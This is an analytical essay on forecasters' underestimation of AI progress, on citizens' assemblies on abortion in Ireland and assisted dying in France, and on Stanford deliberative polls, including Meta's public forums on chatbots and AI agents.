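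Some forecasters did well on capabilities too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey about benchmark scores at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, where the best score had been 2% until a new OpenAI model reached 24%, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were fairly close on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, where they predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, where they were 20 points too low. People who follow AI can evidently predict steep progress a year ahead, although the OSWorld and Cybench forecasts were again too low.

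Experts can also underestimate AI's dangerous abilities. In a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that AI had crossed one critical threshold in early 2025, which most of the experts had not expected before 2030.

The largest surprises came in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. (These are seven famous problems chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million prize.) Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

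OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which he found working with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had confirmed it.

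This single outcome is stronger evidence about the forecasters than the 2024 presidential election was. Trump's win favoured a 60% forecast over a 50% one by only 1.2 to 1. The solution of a Millennium problem favours a hypothetical 40% forecast over the 5% forecast by 8 to 1. The forecasters of summer 2026 were also looking only a few months ahead and had watched the FrontierMath scores climb. According to Alexander, AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but they too have underestimated AI progress.

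### Why the forecasts were too low

Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate and adjust it cautiously, which works badly when change is faster than it was in the past cases. Their forecasts of the causes of AI progress suggest this happened in 2022. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares them with the estimates of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. They expected better algorithms to multiply the effect of a given amount of computing by 1.2 to 1.6 each year, while Epoch's range was 1.6 to 4.5.

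Multiplying the high ends of the superforecasters' two ranges gives growth of about 1.8 times a year, which is still below the 2.2 times given by the low ends of Epoch's ranges. Epoch's figures are also estimates, but a forecaster who expected computing and algorithms to improve at the slower rate would expect lower scores on every benchmark.

AI did have a past to learn from, though, and extending past trends beat the individual participants over the 38 questions overall. But it was hard to choose which trend to extend. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. That compromise is sensible in fields where unusual spurts fade, but here it predicted progress that was too slow. Todd also misread how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic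 scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that seems stuck near zero may be about to climb fast.

Sempere suggests that forecasters had adapted to a long period of technological stagnation, much as startups adapted to low interest rates. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that people who instead expected exponential trends to continue predicted AI's technical progress well, but did much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture, which will increasingly determine what happens with AI.

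A second explanation is that the misses were not separate. If the four AI results in the tournament were independent, one could multiply the probabilities in each column of the table:

superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 1 in 32,000

experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 1 in 500

The results would then favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But general progress in language models drove all four results, and the growth forecasts above are evidence that participants misjudged that progress. If the four results count as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, the range of ratios for the individual rows. This advantage is modest, and the experts also thought the outcomes unlikely.

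Correlation is a weaker defence of the forecasting record since 2022. Bad luck can make many forecasts miss in the same direction once, but if forecasters learn from each surprise, their later forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. Forecasts made in 2022, 2025 and the summer of 2026 were mostly too low, though the survey about 2025 benchmarks was a partial exception. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately after that.

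Forecasters may also have distrusted claims because they sounded dramatic. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". General caution about technology can't fully explain this distrust, since the tournament's participants expected far too much of hydrogen and carbon capture. Doubt that AI would soon have new ideas fits better. Todd had assumed that AI might solve hard problems with known answers well before it had new ideas, and so forecast a long gap between success on FrontierMath and the solution of a famous open problem, but the actual gap was a matter of months.

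The forecast an official receives also depends on which good forecasters were invited, because "superforecasters" disagree about AI. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record that expected more change from AI than the institute's superforecasters did. Metaculus users put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, five times the tournament's 0.38%, though the two questions used different definitions.

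Alexander reports that some experts do not think there is a problem to explain, and there is a reasonable case for that view. Even good forecasters will sometimes be surprised, one fast stretch of progress produces many surprises at once, and critics are more likely to collect misses than successes. If AI had stalled after 2022, the same cautious forecasts would now look sensible. When Open Philanthropy pooled the questions from an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress, it found no sign that the crowd leaned towards optimism or pessimism, although the forecasts only narrowly beat chance.

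This defence works fairly well for 2022, when a calm observer could have expected slower growth. It is much less convincing for the 5% forecast of 2026, which people and machines made after several years of errors in the same direction. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

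## Citizens' assemblies on abortion in Ireland and assisted dying in France

No later event can settle whether abortion or assisted dying should be legal, whereas forecasts about AI in 2030 will turn out right or wrong. Both questions were familiar when Ireland and France gave them to citizens' assemblies. Campaigners had argued about them for decades, and organisers could draw on doctors' experience and other countries' laws. The questions were hard because they mattered so much to people, many of whom had firm convictions or had lived through an unwanted pregnancy or a relative's painful death.

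### Ireland's assembly and the 2018 referendum

Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution in 1983. It acknowledged "the right to life of the unborn" alongside the mother's equal right to life (quoted in Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). The amendment ruled out nearly all abortions, and only another referendum could change it.

The Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, referred the amendment to an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. A polling company recruited the members door to door to match the population in age, sex, region and social class. They met between 15 October 2016 and 23 April 2017 and heard medical, legal and ethical experts as well as campaigners (Oireachtas, 2017). Women also described how the abortion laws had affected them. Laffoy gave them special thanks, according to the Irish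 Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legislate for abortion*.

On the last weekend the members voted in a series of secret ballots. They decided first whether to keep the article unchanged, then whether to delete or replace it, then what should take its place, and finally when abortion should be legal. A single vote for or against abortion would have hidden the views of any member who opposed abortion on request but wanted a change for the gravest medical cases.

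Most members voted to replace the article with a provision on legislation, "for the avoidance of doubt", as Laffoy put it in Donegal Woman (2017). Amnesty International (2017), which campaigned for reform, describes a two-thirds majority for allowing abortion on request at least in early pregnancy, and larger majorities for allowing it later in specific circumstances.

Politicians then altered this advice. In December 2017, a parliamentary committee reviewing the assembly's report concluded that the article should be repealed without replacement (Oireachtas, 2017). The government moved back towards the assembly's version and asked voters to replace the article with a sentence allowing parliament to regulate abortion by law. Before the vote, it published the outline of a bill that would allow abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The bill was narrower than the assembly's advice because it excluded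 some later abortions that members had supported, such as those for serious but non-fatal fetal abnormalities.

On 25 May 2018 about two thirds of voters chose repeal.

### What the Irish assembly caused

Much of the change in opinion came before the assembly. politicalreform.ie's *Analysis of the abortion (8th amendment) referendum, May 2018* (2018) compares the 1983 vote with the 2018 exit poll. The share voting against the Eighth Amendment rose from 38% to 66% among men and from 25% to 72% among women, an average of about one percentage point a year over 35 years. At a steady pace, opposition would have grown by only about a point between the assembly's last ballot and the referendum, so a large majority would already have opposed the amendment by the time of that ballot.

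In the chapter *The 2018 abortion referendum: over before it began!*, Reidy traces the change to economic growth and social modernisation from the 1960s onwards. *The death of conservative Ireland* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) also finds that age and the long-standing divide between liberals and conservatives were central to the result.

Elkink and colleagues did find, however, that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote for repeal. They conclude that actively involving citizens in a debate is a fruitful way to make voters more willing to depart from the status quo. The survey evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because people who follow politics closely are more likely to have heard of an assembly and may have favoured repeal anyway. Two members of the team, David Farrell and Jane Suiter, had also helped run the pilot that preceded Ireland's official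 assemblies, so they were not disinterested.

Even if the whole association were causal, it would have to be very large to explain why repeal passed. With two thirds voting Yes, repeal would have failed only if about one voter in six had switched to No. If, hypothetically, 60% of voters had heard of the assembly and knowing about it made each of them 10 percentage points more likely to vote Yes, the assembly would have added 6 points to the Yes vote. Repeal would have won comfortably without them.

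The assembly probably mattered more to politicians than to voters. Governments had long avoided abortion, which divided the larger parties internally. The assembly gave them a specific proposal from people who were not seeking election, and a committee whose job was to respond to it. The proposal to allow abortion on request went further than many politicians had expected, but the committee and the government kept it for early pregnancy. No one can know what would have happened without the assembly, but a later referendum or a more cautious bill seems more likely than a No vote.

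Two further referendums show that an assembly's endorsement can do little on its own. In March 2024 the Irish government asked voters to widen the constitution's definition of the family and to replace its reference to a woman's "life within the home" with a clause on care. A citizens' assembly on gender equality had recommended changes to both passages. About two thirds of voters rejected the first proposal, and nearly three quarters rejected the second.

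The government had changed the wording here too. The assembly wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The government's text said the state would "strive to support" care that family members give one another. Disability campaigners objected that this treated care as mainly a family's duty. The assembly had also asked for protection of the family to extend beyond married couples. The government proposed to cover "other durable relationships", a phrase opponents said nobody could define.

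So the defeats do not show how voters would have judged the assembly's own recommendations, but they are evidence against the idea that voters defer to an assembly. Voters also rejected a recommendation from Ireland's earlier constitutional convention, which had supported both same-sex marriage and a lower minimum age for presidents. On the same day in 2015, they approved same-sex marriage by a wide margin and rejected the lower age by a wider one. Unlike the proposals that failed, same-sex marriage and abortion reform had large movements behind them.

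### France's convention on the end of life

In September 2022 France's national ethics committee said that the country could ethically allow active help to die, provided it also improved palliative care. President Emmanuel Macron announced a citizens' convention the same day. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory body that represents employers, unions and associations, organised the convention.

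According to the convention's final report, published by CESE, 184 people aged 20 to 87 met for 27 days in nine sessions between December 2022 and April 2023. The prime minister had asked them whether the existing framework suited the different situations people face at the end of life or needed changes. Since 2016, French doctors had been able to sedate some dying patients deeply until death, but could not give them a lethal drug.

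The members agreed most strongly about ordinary care. They voted on 105 proposals to improve it and adopted 65, including equal access to palliative care everywhere in France, which 92% supported. A smaller majority, 76%, favoured active help to die, while 23% opposed it.

That 76% included substantial disagreement over which methods to allow. French debate distinguishes assisted suicide, in which patients take the lethal drug themselves, from euthanasia, in which someone else administers it. Forty percent of members wanted patients to choose freely between the two, and 28% wanted assisted suicide with euthanasia as an exception. Another 10% wanted only assisted suicide and 3% only euthanasia. No version had a majority, although most members favoured some combination of both methods.

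The organisers did not press members to agree on one version. Halfway through, members formed opinion groups, ranging from those who wanted only the existing law properly applied to those who would allow access without requiring a medical condition. Each group wrote its own arguments for the report. Together, the groups produced 19 models of who should qualify, and the convention voted on them.

In the detailed votes on each safeguard, members could answer yes or no, abstain, or state that they opposed active help to die altogether. For example, 85% agreed that a patient must be able to change their mind about assisted suicide up to the last moment, 4% disagreed, and 10% recorded their opposition to the whole practice. The fourth answer meant that opponents did not have to vote for a safeguard in a system they rejected or appear to oppose the safeguard itself.

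This treatment of the minority seems to have earned some acceptance. The organisers report in CESE's *Fin de vie* (2026) that 92% approved the final report, so at most 8% withheld approval, while 23% opposed active help to die. If the same people took part in both votes, at least 15%, or about two thirds of the opponents, accepted the report despite opposing its main recommendation. That is better evidence of legitimacy than the 76%, though these people had spent 27 days in the process, and opponents outside it had no comparable reason to accept the outcome.

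### Testimony, small groups and time

Personal testimony brought emotion into both assemblies. The Irish members heard from women who had lived under the abortion laws. The French members received written accounts of 12 patients and heard from carers and advocates for people with incurable diseases, and some arranged their own visits to palliative care units. Such testimony is relevant evidence about what a law does to people, but it can give extra weight to harms that someone can describe firsthand. A woman can describe travelling abroad for an abortion, but the fetus whose life the Eighth Amendment was meant to protect cannot testify. Likewise, people who fear that legal euthanasia will put pressure on the vulnerable describe harms that have not yet happened in their country.

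The French organisers used several methods to keep discussion from splitting into two camps. Members talked in pairs and in groups of 10, 30 and 60 before debating in the full chamber, and the organisers randomly reshuffled the groups at each session. Members didn't join like-minded groups until the deliberation phase began. Facilitators made sure everyone could speak, guarantors watched for breaches of the rules, and fact-checkers answered factual questions quickly so groups didn't get stuck on them.

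The debates in the chamber were broadcast live, which put more pressure on speakers than closed sessions would have. In Ireland, the secret ballot let members vote differently from how they had spoken, without having to explain themselves to campaigners or neighbours.

The spacing of the sessions may have helped as much as any of this. Irish members deliberated on abortion over five weekends spread across several months, according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. The French sessions usually lasted three days and came two weeks apart. Members could go home after a distressing session, talk to other people and return with questions. All 184 French members stayed to the end, according to the final report, though they were volunteers and spent a whole winter discussing death. Neither country tested these methods separately, so it is unknown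 which helped most.

### Who accepts the invitation

People selected by lottery can decline to take part. The French organisers called randomly generated telephone numbers, 85% of them mobile, and filled quotas for sex, age, region, type of urban area, education and occupation. They set no quotas for religion or attitudes to assisted dying.

A small difference in willingness can matter. Suppose 60% of the public support a reform, and 6% of supporters accept an invitation but only 4% of opponents do. Supporters will then make up 69% of the assembly:

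(0.60 × 0.06) ÷ (0.60 × 0.06 + 0.40 × 0.04) = 0.69

Quotas for age or region would not correct this if supporters were keener in every age group and region. A 27-day commitment presumably also discourages people with little interest in the topic, whatever their views.

Defenders of the Irish assembly can cite the referendum as a rough check on how representative it was. About two thirds of the assembly wanted abortion on request in early pregnancy, and about two thirds of voters later chose repeal. A badly skewed assembly would probably have differed more from the voters. The match rules out extreme bias, but moderate bias remains possible because the voters answered a somewhat different question a year later, and even a perfectly random sample of 99 people has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

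France held no referendum to compare with the convention's vote. The convention's 76% support was consistent with opinion polls, which had long shown large majorities for legal change, but members of parliament were much more evenly divided.

### Who frames the question and picks the speakers

Organisers could also influence the result through the briefing, the speakers and the question. Members of the French assembly had to decide whether the framework suited "the different situations" people face. They could justifiably answer no if the law failed just one type of patient, and 82% answered no. A question about whether doctors should ever help to end a life would have given the discussion a different starting point.

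The order of speakers could also have mattered. At the first session, the panel on other countries had one speaker from Belgium, where euthanasia is legal, and two from Dignitas, a Swiss organisation that assists suicides. Members therefore heard from speakers from countries where assisted dying is legal before they heard much from French palliative care teams.

Later sessions partly balanced this. Members met leaders of five religious traditions and representatives of the French palliative care society, and watched the society's president debate the head of the main campaign for assisted dying. They also heard from Theo Boer, who once sat on a Dutch committee that reviews euthanasia cases and has since become a critic of the system.

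Support barely changed between the two main votes, whereas one might expect it to climb if the organisers were steering members. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that in February 2023, with 167 members present, 75% wanted to allow active help to die and 19% did not. By April the figures were 76% and 23%. Undecided members seem to have moved mostly towards No, though differences in attendance may explain part of the change.

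Those two votes do not rule out an influence on members during the first five sessions, when they heard most of the speakers. Neither the Irish nor the French assembly had the kind of control group deliberative polls use, so nobody can tell how much the evidence changed members' minds or in which direction.

Procedural rules can also tilt a report. Proposals on palliative care needed about two thirds of the vote to enter the French report, while the steps in a procedure for active help to die needed only half. The lower threshold made it easier to add detail to the contested part of the report. It did not decide the central question, since the 76% vote on that question would have passed either threshold.

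### What the French government and parliament did with the advice

The day after the convention finished, Macron received its members and promised a bill by the end of summer 2023, along with a ten-year plan for palliative care, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. Yaël Braun-Pivet, the president of the National Assembly, assured members that every parliamentarian would read every line of their report. The newspaper openly questioned whether that would happen.

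Passing the law took three more years. The government presented its bill in 2024, but the bill's progress ended when Macron dissolved the National Assembly that June. Deputies later revived the subject with a new bill. Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected this bill three times before the National Assembly passed it on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, with 29 abstentions. Among deputies who voted for or against, 55% supported it, far below the convention's 76%.

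The Constitutional Council upheld the law on 14 August, with three reservations about how to interpret it, according to AP-HP's *Décision n° 2026-910 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026), a note by the Paris public hospitals. It became law four days later. Patients must be adults with a serious and incurable illness at an advanced stage, and their suffering must resist treatment or be unbearable to them. A doctor decides after consulting a panel of several professions, and the patient must wait at least two days before confirming the request. Patients must normally take the drug themselves, and a doctor or nurse may give it only if the patient is physically unable to, according to 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026).

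The table compares the law with the convention's votes. The figures in the last three rows are for euthanasia, and those for assisted suicide differ slightly.

| Issue | Convention, 2023 | Law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the drug | 40% wanted a free choice; 28% wanted euthanasia only as an exception | The patient, with an exception for physical incapacity |
| Minors | No proposal on requests by minors reached 50% | Adults only |
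| Unconscious patients | 65% would accept a request through advance directives or a trusted person | The patient must be able to express a free and informed wish |
| Staff who object | 76% wanted a right to refuse | Right to refuse |
| Oversight | 78% wanted a supervisory commission | Supervisory commission |

On the first issue, parliament chose the version with less support in the convention. That is a reason to doubt that the convention's members wrote the law, but parliament did not obviously betray their advice. Supporters of a free choice presumably prefer a limited right to no right at all, and 51% of members had agreed that patients should be told that assisted suicide takes precedence. Parliament departed more clearly from the convention's advice by excluding unconscious patients.

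Macron had made end-of-life reform a commitment of his second term, so critics can make the broader complaint that a leader who expects an assembly to agree can convene one, cite its majority and take credit for listening. A politician who quotes only the 76% majority also leaves out the convention's disagreements. Jean-Noël Jourdan, one of its members, told a parliamentary committee that the 184 citizens could not reach a single position on active help to die, according to the Assemblée nationale.

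CESE's president, Claire Thoury, replies that conventions do not replace parliament and are meant to set out the terms of a debate. That is a fair account of their legal role, and elected deputies had good reason to decide for themselves on a matter of life and death. But it also makes the convention's influence almost impossible to disprove, because organisers can claim success if parliament follows the advice and say that the convention enriched the debate if parliament departs from it.

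Palliative care is the clearer test, because the members were nearly unanimous on it. Parliament passed a separate law on it in 2026, but Lombard wrote in September that both laws still needed considerable preparation (*Lois sur la fin de vie*, 2026). Since then, the government has moved quickly on assisted dying. The health minister confirmed in November that it would be available from January 2027 (Blick, *La loi française sur l'aide à mourir entrera en vigueur*, 2026). Robillard describes a draft decree from early December that sets out each step of the procedure (*Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir*, 2026). If a patient asks for palliative care, the assessing doctor must contact specialist teams, and the procedure ends if the patient cannot get that care.

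Four organisations of health workers complained in November that the regulations on palliative care had still not appeared, and questioned the government's priorities. Gènéthique, a site that opposes assisted dying, carried their statement in *La HAS publie ses recommandations pour l’« aide à mourir »* (2026). But their complaint is consistent with the convention's votes, in which more of the 184 members wanted palliative care than help to die. Unless the regulations appear within weeks, France will begin to offer help to die before it has set the rules for palliative care.

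## Deliberative polls on partisan disputes and on AI

Unlike the Irish and French assemblies, deliberative polls often have a control group. Researchers at Stanford University have used the method on partisan disputes in the United States and, more recently, on how AI chatbots should behave, a subject on which few people had taken sides.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries, 526 registered voters from around the United States travelled to Dallas for America in One Room, a long weekend of discussion. All but three stayed to the end. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, compared them with a control group of 844 voters.

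Both groups rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of them as extremely polarised, meaning that at least 15% of Democrats were at one end of the scale, at least 15% of Republicans were at the other, and most members of each party were on the same side of the scale as their party's extreme.

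By the end of the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26 polarised proposals. The change was statistically significant compared with the control group on 20. The table gives average ratings before and after for four of these proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn child | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
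| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

When the gap between the parties shrank, it was usually not because they had met in the middle. Both parties became more welcoming to refugees, and the gap shrank because Republicans moved more than twice as far as Democrats. Both parties turned against the savings bond that a Democratic presidential candidate had made central to his campaign, and Democratic support fell from 62% to 21%. On the Green New Deal, the parties ended slightly further apart.

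Opinion generally moved towards the Democratic position on immigration, but on the economy it moved away from expensive Democratic programmes. A weekend on either topic alone would have looked like a victory for one party. Whoever chooses the topics therefore has considerable influence over the headline result, even if every briefing is fair.

People with extreme views moderated too. Among those who had started at 0 or 10, the two parties' averages moved closer on all 26 proposals. Some of this would happen in any repeated survey, because someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards. But the control group had the same limit, and the difference between the groups was still significant on all 26.

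Participants also rated how warmly they felt towards each party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed. These are large effects for an experiment of this kind, although both ratings were still cold. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, a follow-up to a later event on democratic reform, reports that three national events have now reduced partisan differences. The same team ran all three, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence than a fourth event run by that team.

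### What lasted

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues report questioning the participants and the control group again ten months after Dallas. Participants' views on the polarised proposals had moved much of the way back to where they started. Measured against the control group, the long-term effects on those views "appear to wash out".

People who had spent a weekend on the arguments mostly drifted back toward their earlier views once they returned to their usual friends and news. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this does not matter for public consultation, because the purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds. That is reasonable if a government wants advice on a decision it is about to take, but less reassuring if it needs the public to keep supporting the decision.

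By contrast, voting intentions in October 2020, a year after the event, favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants were following the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their own political opinions worth listening to, and more often knew which party controlled each house of Congress.

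Opinions on policy reverted, yet votes apparently shifted a long way, which is odd. One obvious possible explanation is that people willing to fly to Dallas and talk to opponents were different from the start. Fishkin and colleagues found almost no initial difference in how participants and the control group regarded people who disagreed with them. They also fitted a statistical model to the control group's votes and applied it to the participants. The model predicted most participants' votes well, but underestimated support for Biden among those whose policy views were moderate or slightly liberal. These checks make simple self-selection less likely, but one event in one unusual election year is weak evidence for such a large effect. If the effect is real, organisers can hardly describe an event as neutral when it helps one candidate this much. Fishkin and colleagues reply that in a different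 election the parties' positions could easily be reversed.

### Why discussion drove people apart in Colorado

Fishkin and the law professor Bruce Ackerman once proposed a national Deliberation Day, on which large numbers of people would discuss the issues in small groups before an election. To test what might go wrong, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Groups from each city separately discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, add that opinions within each camp became more alike, and that both changes appeared even when people answered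 anonymously.

Sunstein gives two reasons for this pattern. First, the arguments raised in a like-minded group mostly favor one side. If each of six liberals knows a different argument for civil unions and none knows a good one against, each hears five new arguments for a view they already held. Second, people compare themselves with the rest of the group and adjust their position to fit in.

The Dallas organisers tried to block both processes. They assigned people to groups at random, so participants met supporters of the other party. The briefing set out the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, and moderators raised any that the group had missed. The groups took no votes or shows of hands, and participants gave their final views only in a confidential questionnaire. The Colorado groups, by contrast, were like-minded by design and tried to reach a common position.

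Confidential answers cannot be the main explanation, since the Colorado participants also became more extreme in their anonymous answers. However, they had already moved towards a group position in open discussion, so the anonymity may have come too late to help. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered. The groups discussed different issues at least twelve years apart, and the Dallas event lasted from Thursday to Sunday.

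Other research tests parts of the deliberative process separately. Fishkin and colleagues cite two deliberative polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all, so on those topics a good briefing was not enough without discussion. They also cite a Finnish experiment by Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä, which comes closest to isolating the effect of mixed groups. Participants discussed immigration in either like-minded or mixed groups, and all of them had information, a moderator and rules for discussion. The like-minded groups did not become more extreme, and people opposed to immigration became somewhat more tolerant even in like-minded groups.

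If the Finnish result holds elsewhere, information and moderation can prevent polarisation even where organisers cannot form groups with mixed views. That would matter for national-scale discussions, since neighbours in places like Boulder tend to agree. But the result comes from a single experiment on one topic, and nobody has separately varied the briefing, the moderator, the mix of people and the request for a joint verdict.

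### Meta's forums on chatbots and AI agents

Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, has used deliberative polls to ask the public about its products. Its first with Stanford, in 2022, dealt with bullying in virtual reality. Three later forums concerned AI. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, cover the one in 2023, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers the one in 2024. Several other companies joined the third, which Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions.)

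| Forum | Countries | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | How chatbots should treat their users |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | Nearly 900 | How personal, proactive and humanlike AI agents should be |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | How people should use AI agents and where they see most value in them |

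In 2023, participants met by video over one weekend and discussed 38 proposals. Software moderated the small groups by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet members and stepping in when somebody was rude. It did not draft statements for the group to agree on, as some AI mediators do. Another 1,108 people formed the control group.

Participants cared most about whether users know what a chatbot is doing. Support for letting chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them fell in all four countries, from 44% to 34% in the United States. American support for allowing this when users know about it and can delete their history rose from 67% to 78%. Majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that seem as human as possible if the user is told, and rejected them if not. When participants were asked simply whether chatbots should be humanlike, only Spain had a majority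 in favour, at 54%.

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. Participants also became more aware of some of AI's faults. In Spain and the United States, the share agreeing that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points.

In 2024, people in five other countries were more favourable toward humanlike AI. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, they favoured agents that respond to emotional cues, and preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones. They also supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially where users have control. The difference could reflect the countries, the questions or another year's experience of AI, and there is no way to tell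 from the forums how much each contributed.

Chang and colleagues overstate the case when they call the 2023 participants highly representative. YouGov, a polling company, interviewed about 16,000 members of its opt-in panels. A third of them were interested in taking part, and the final participants were 9.4% of those interviewed. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, which seems high for the autumn of 2023 and suggests that people curious about AI were more likely to come. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, sex and education, but that does not correct for curiosity, and neither does comparison with the control group, whose members had also said they were interested.

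### How much the discussions changed

The control group matters more on a new subject, because even people who don't take part change their opinions. Chang and colleagues estimate the forum's effect by subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change. The table shows this estimate for four ratings on a ten-point scale.

| Proposal | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference |
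|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user (Brazil) | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Use the user's emotional cues, if the user knows (Brazil) | +0.48 | +0.49 | −0.01 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user (Germany) | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 |
| Confine a chatbot with an entertaining personality to that role (US) | +0.58 | +0.30 | +0.28 |

Only the first of the four changes is statistically significant when compared with the control group. Without that comparison, all four would have looked like effects of deliberation. Support for chatbots that read emotional cues rose as much among Brazilians who had never joined a discussion as among those who had. Perhaps the first questionnaire made them think about the topic, or they had read or tried something in the meantime. In Dallas, where the topics were familiar, the control group's views barely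 changed.

Chang and colleagues made 36 such comparisons in each country, or 144 in all. Thirty were statistically significant: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum did change some opinions, but it left most roughly where they would have been without it.

Some of the thirty effects are doubtful. The largest German effect was a 1.0-point rise in support for chatbots that draw mainly on national organisations for information. The German participants had started 0.7 points below the control group on that question, so part of the rise may be an unusual sample returning to a more typical answer. The findings on the use of past conversations are better supported because they recurred in separate deliberations. Opposition to secret use grew significantly in three of the four countries, as did support for use that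 people know about and can undo.

Many people formed a view during the weekend instead of changing one. The share of Germans who did not know whether entertainment chatbots should give edgy answers fell from 19% before the discussions to 5% afterwards. In the United States, support for confining an entertainment chatbot to its role rose by 16 points, but the share of "don't know" answers fell by 11, so most of the gain could have come from people who previously had no opinion.

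### Learning, or leaning on the briefing

Opinion should move more easily on a new question, because people have heard fewer arguments about it. A simple model treats someone's opinion as the average of the arguments they know. If they know *n* arguments that point on average to a rating *a*, and a briefing adds *k* more that point to *b*, then:

new opinion = (*n* × *a* + *k* × *b*) ÷ (*n* + *k*)

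Suppose people's ratings are the average of what the arguments they know support. The arguments they already know support a rating of 8, and a balanced briefing adds four that support a 5. Someone who knew 20 arguments would move from 8 to 7.5, while someone who knew only one would move to 5.6. If the briefing left something out, so that its four arguments supported a 6, the first person would end at 7.7 and the second at 6.4. The omission raises the first person's rating by less than 0.2 and the second's by 0.8. People new to a question are moved more by both sound and slanted briefings, so a large shift is no evidence of whether they were informed or misled.

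A study by Cynthia Farrar and others, which Fishkin and colleagues cite, found this difference within a single event. Residents of the New Haven area discussed expanding an airport, which was already a prominent local argument, and sharing tax revenue between towns, which was not. Discussion changed their opinions only slightly on the airport but much more on revenue sharing.

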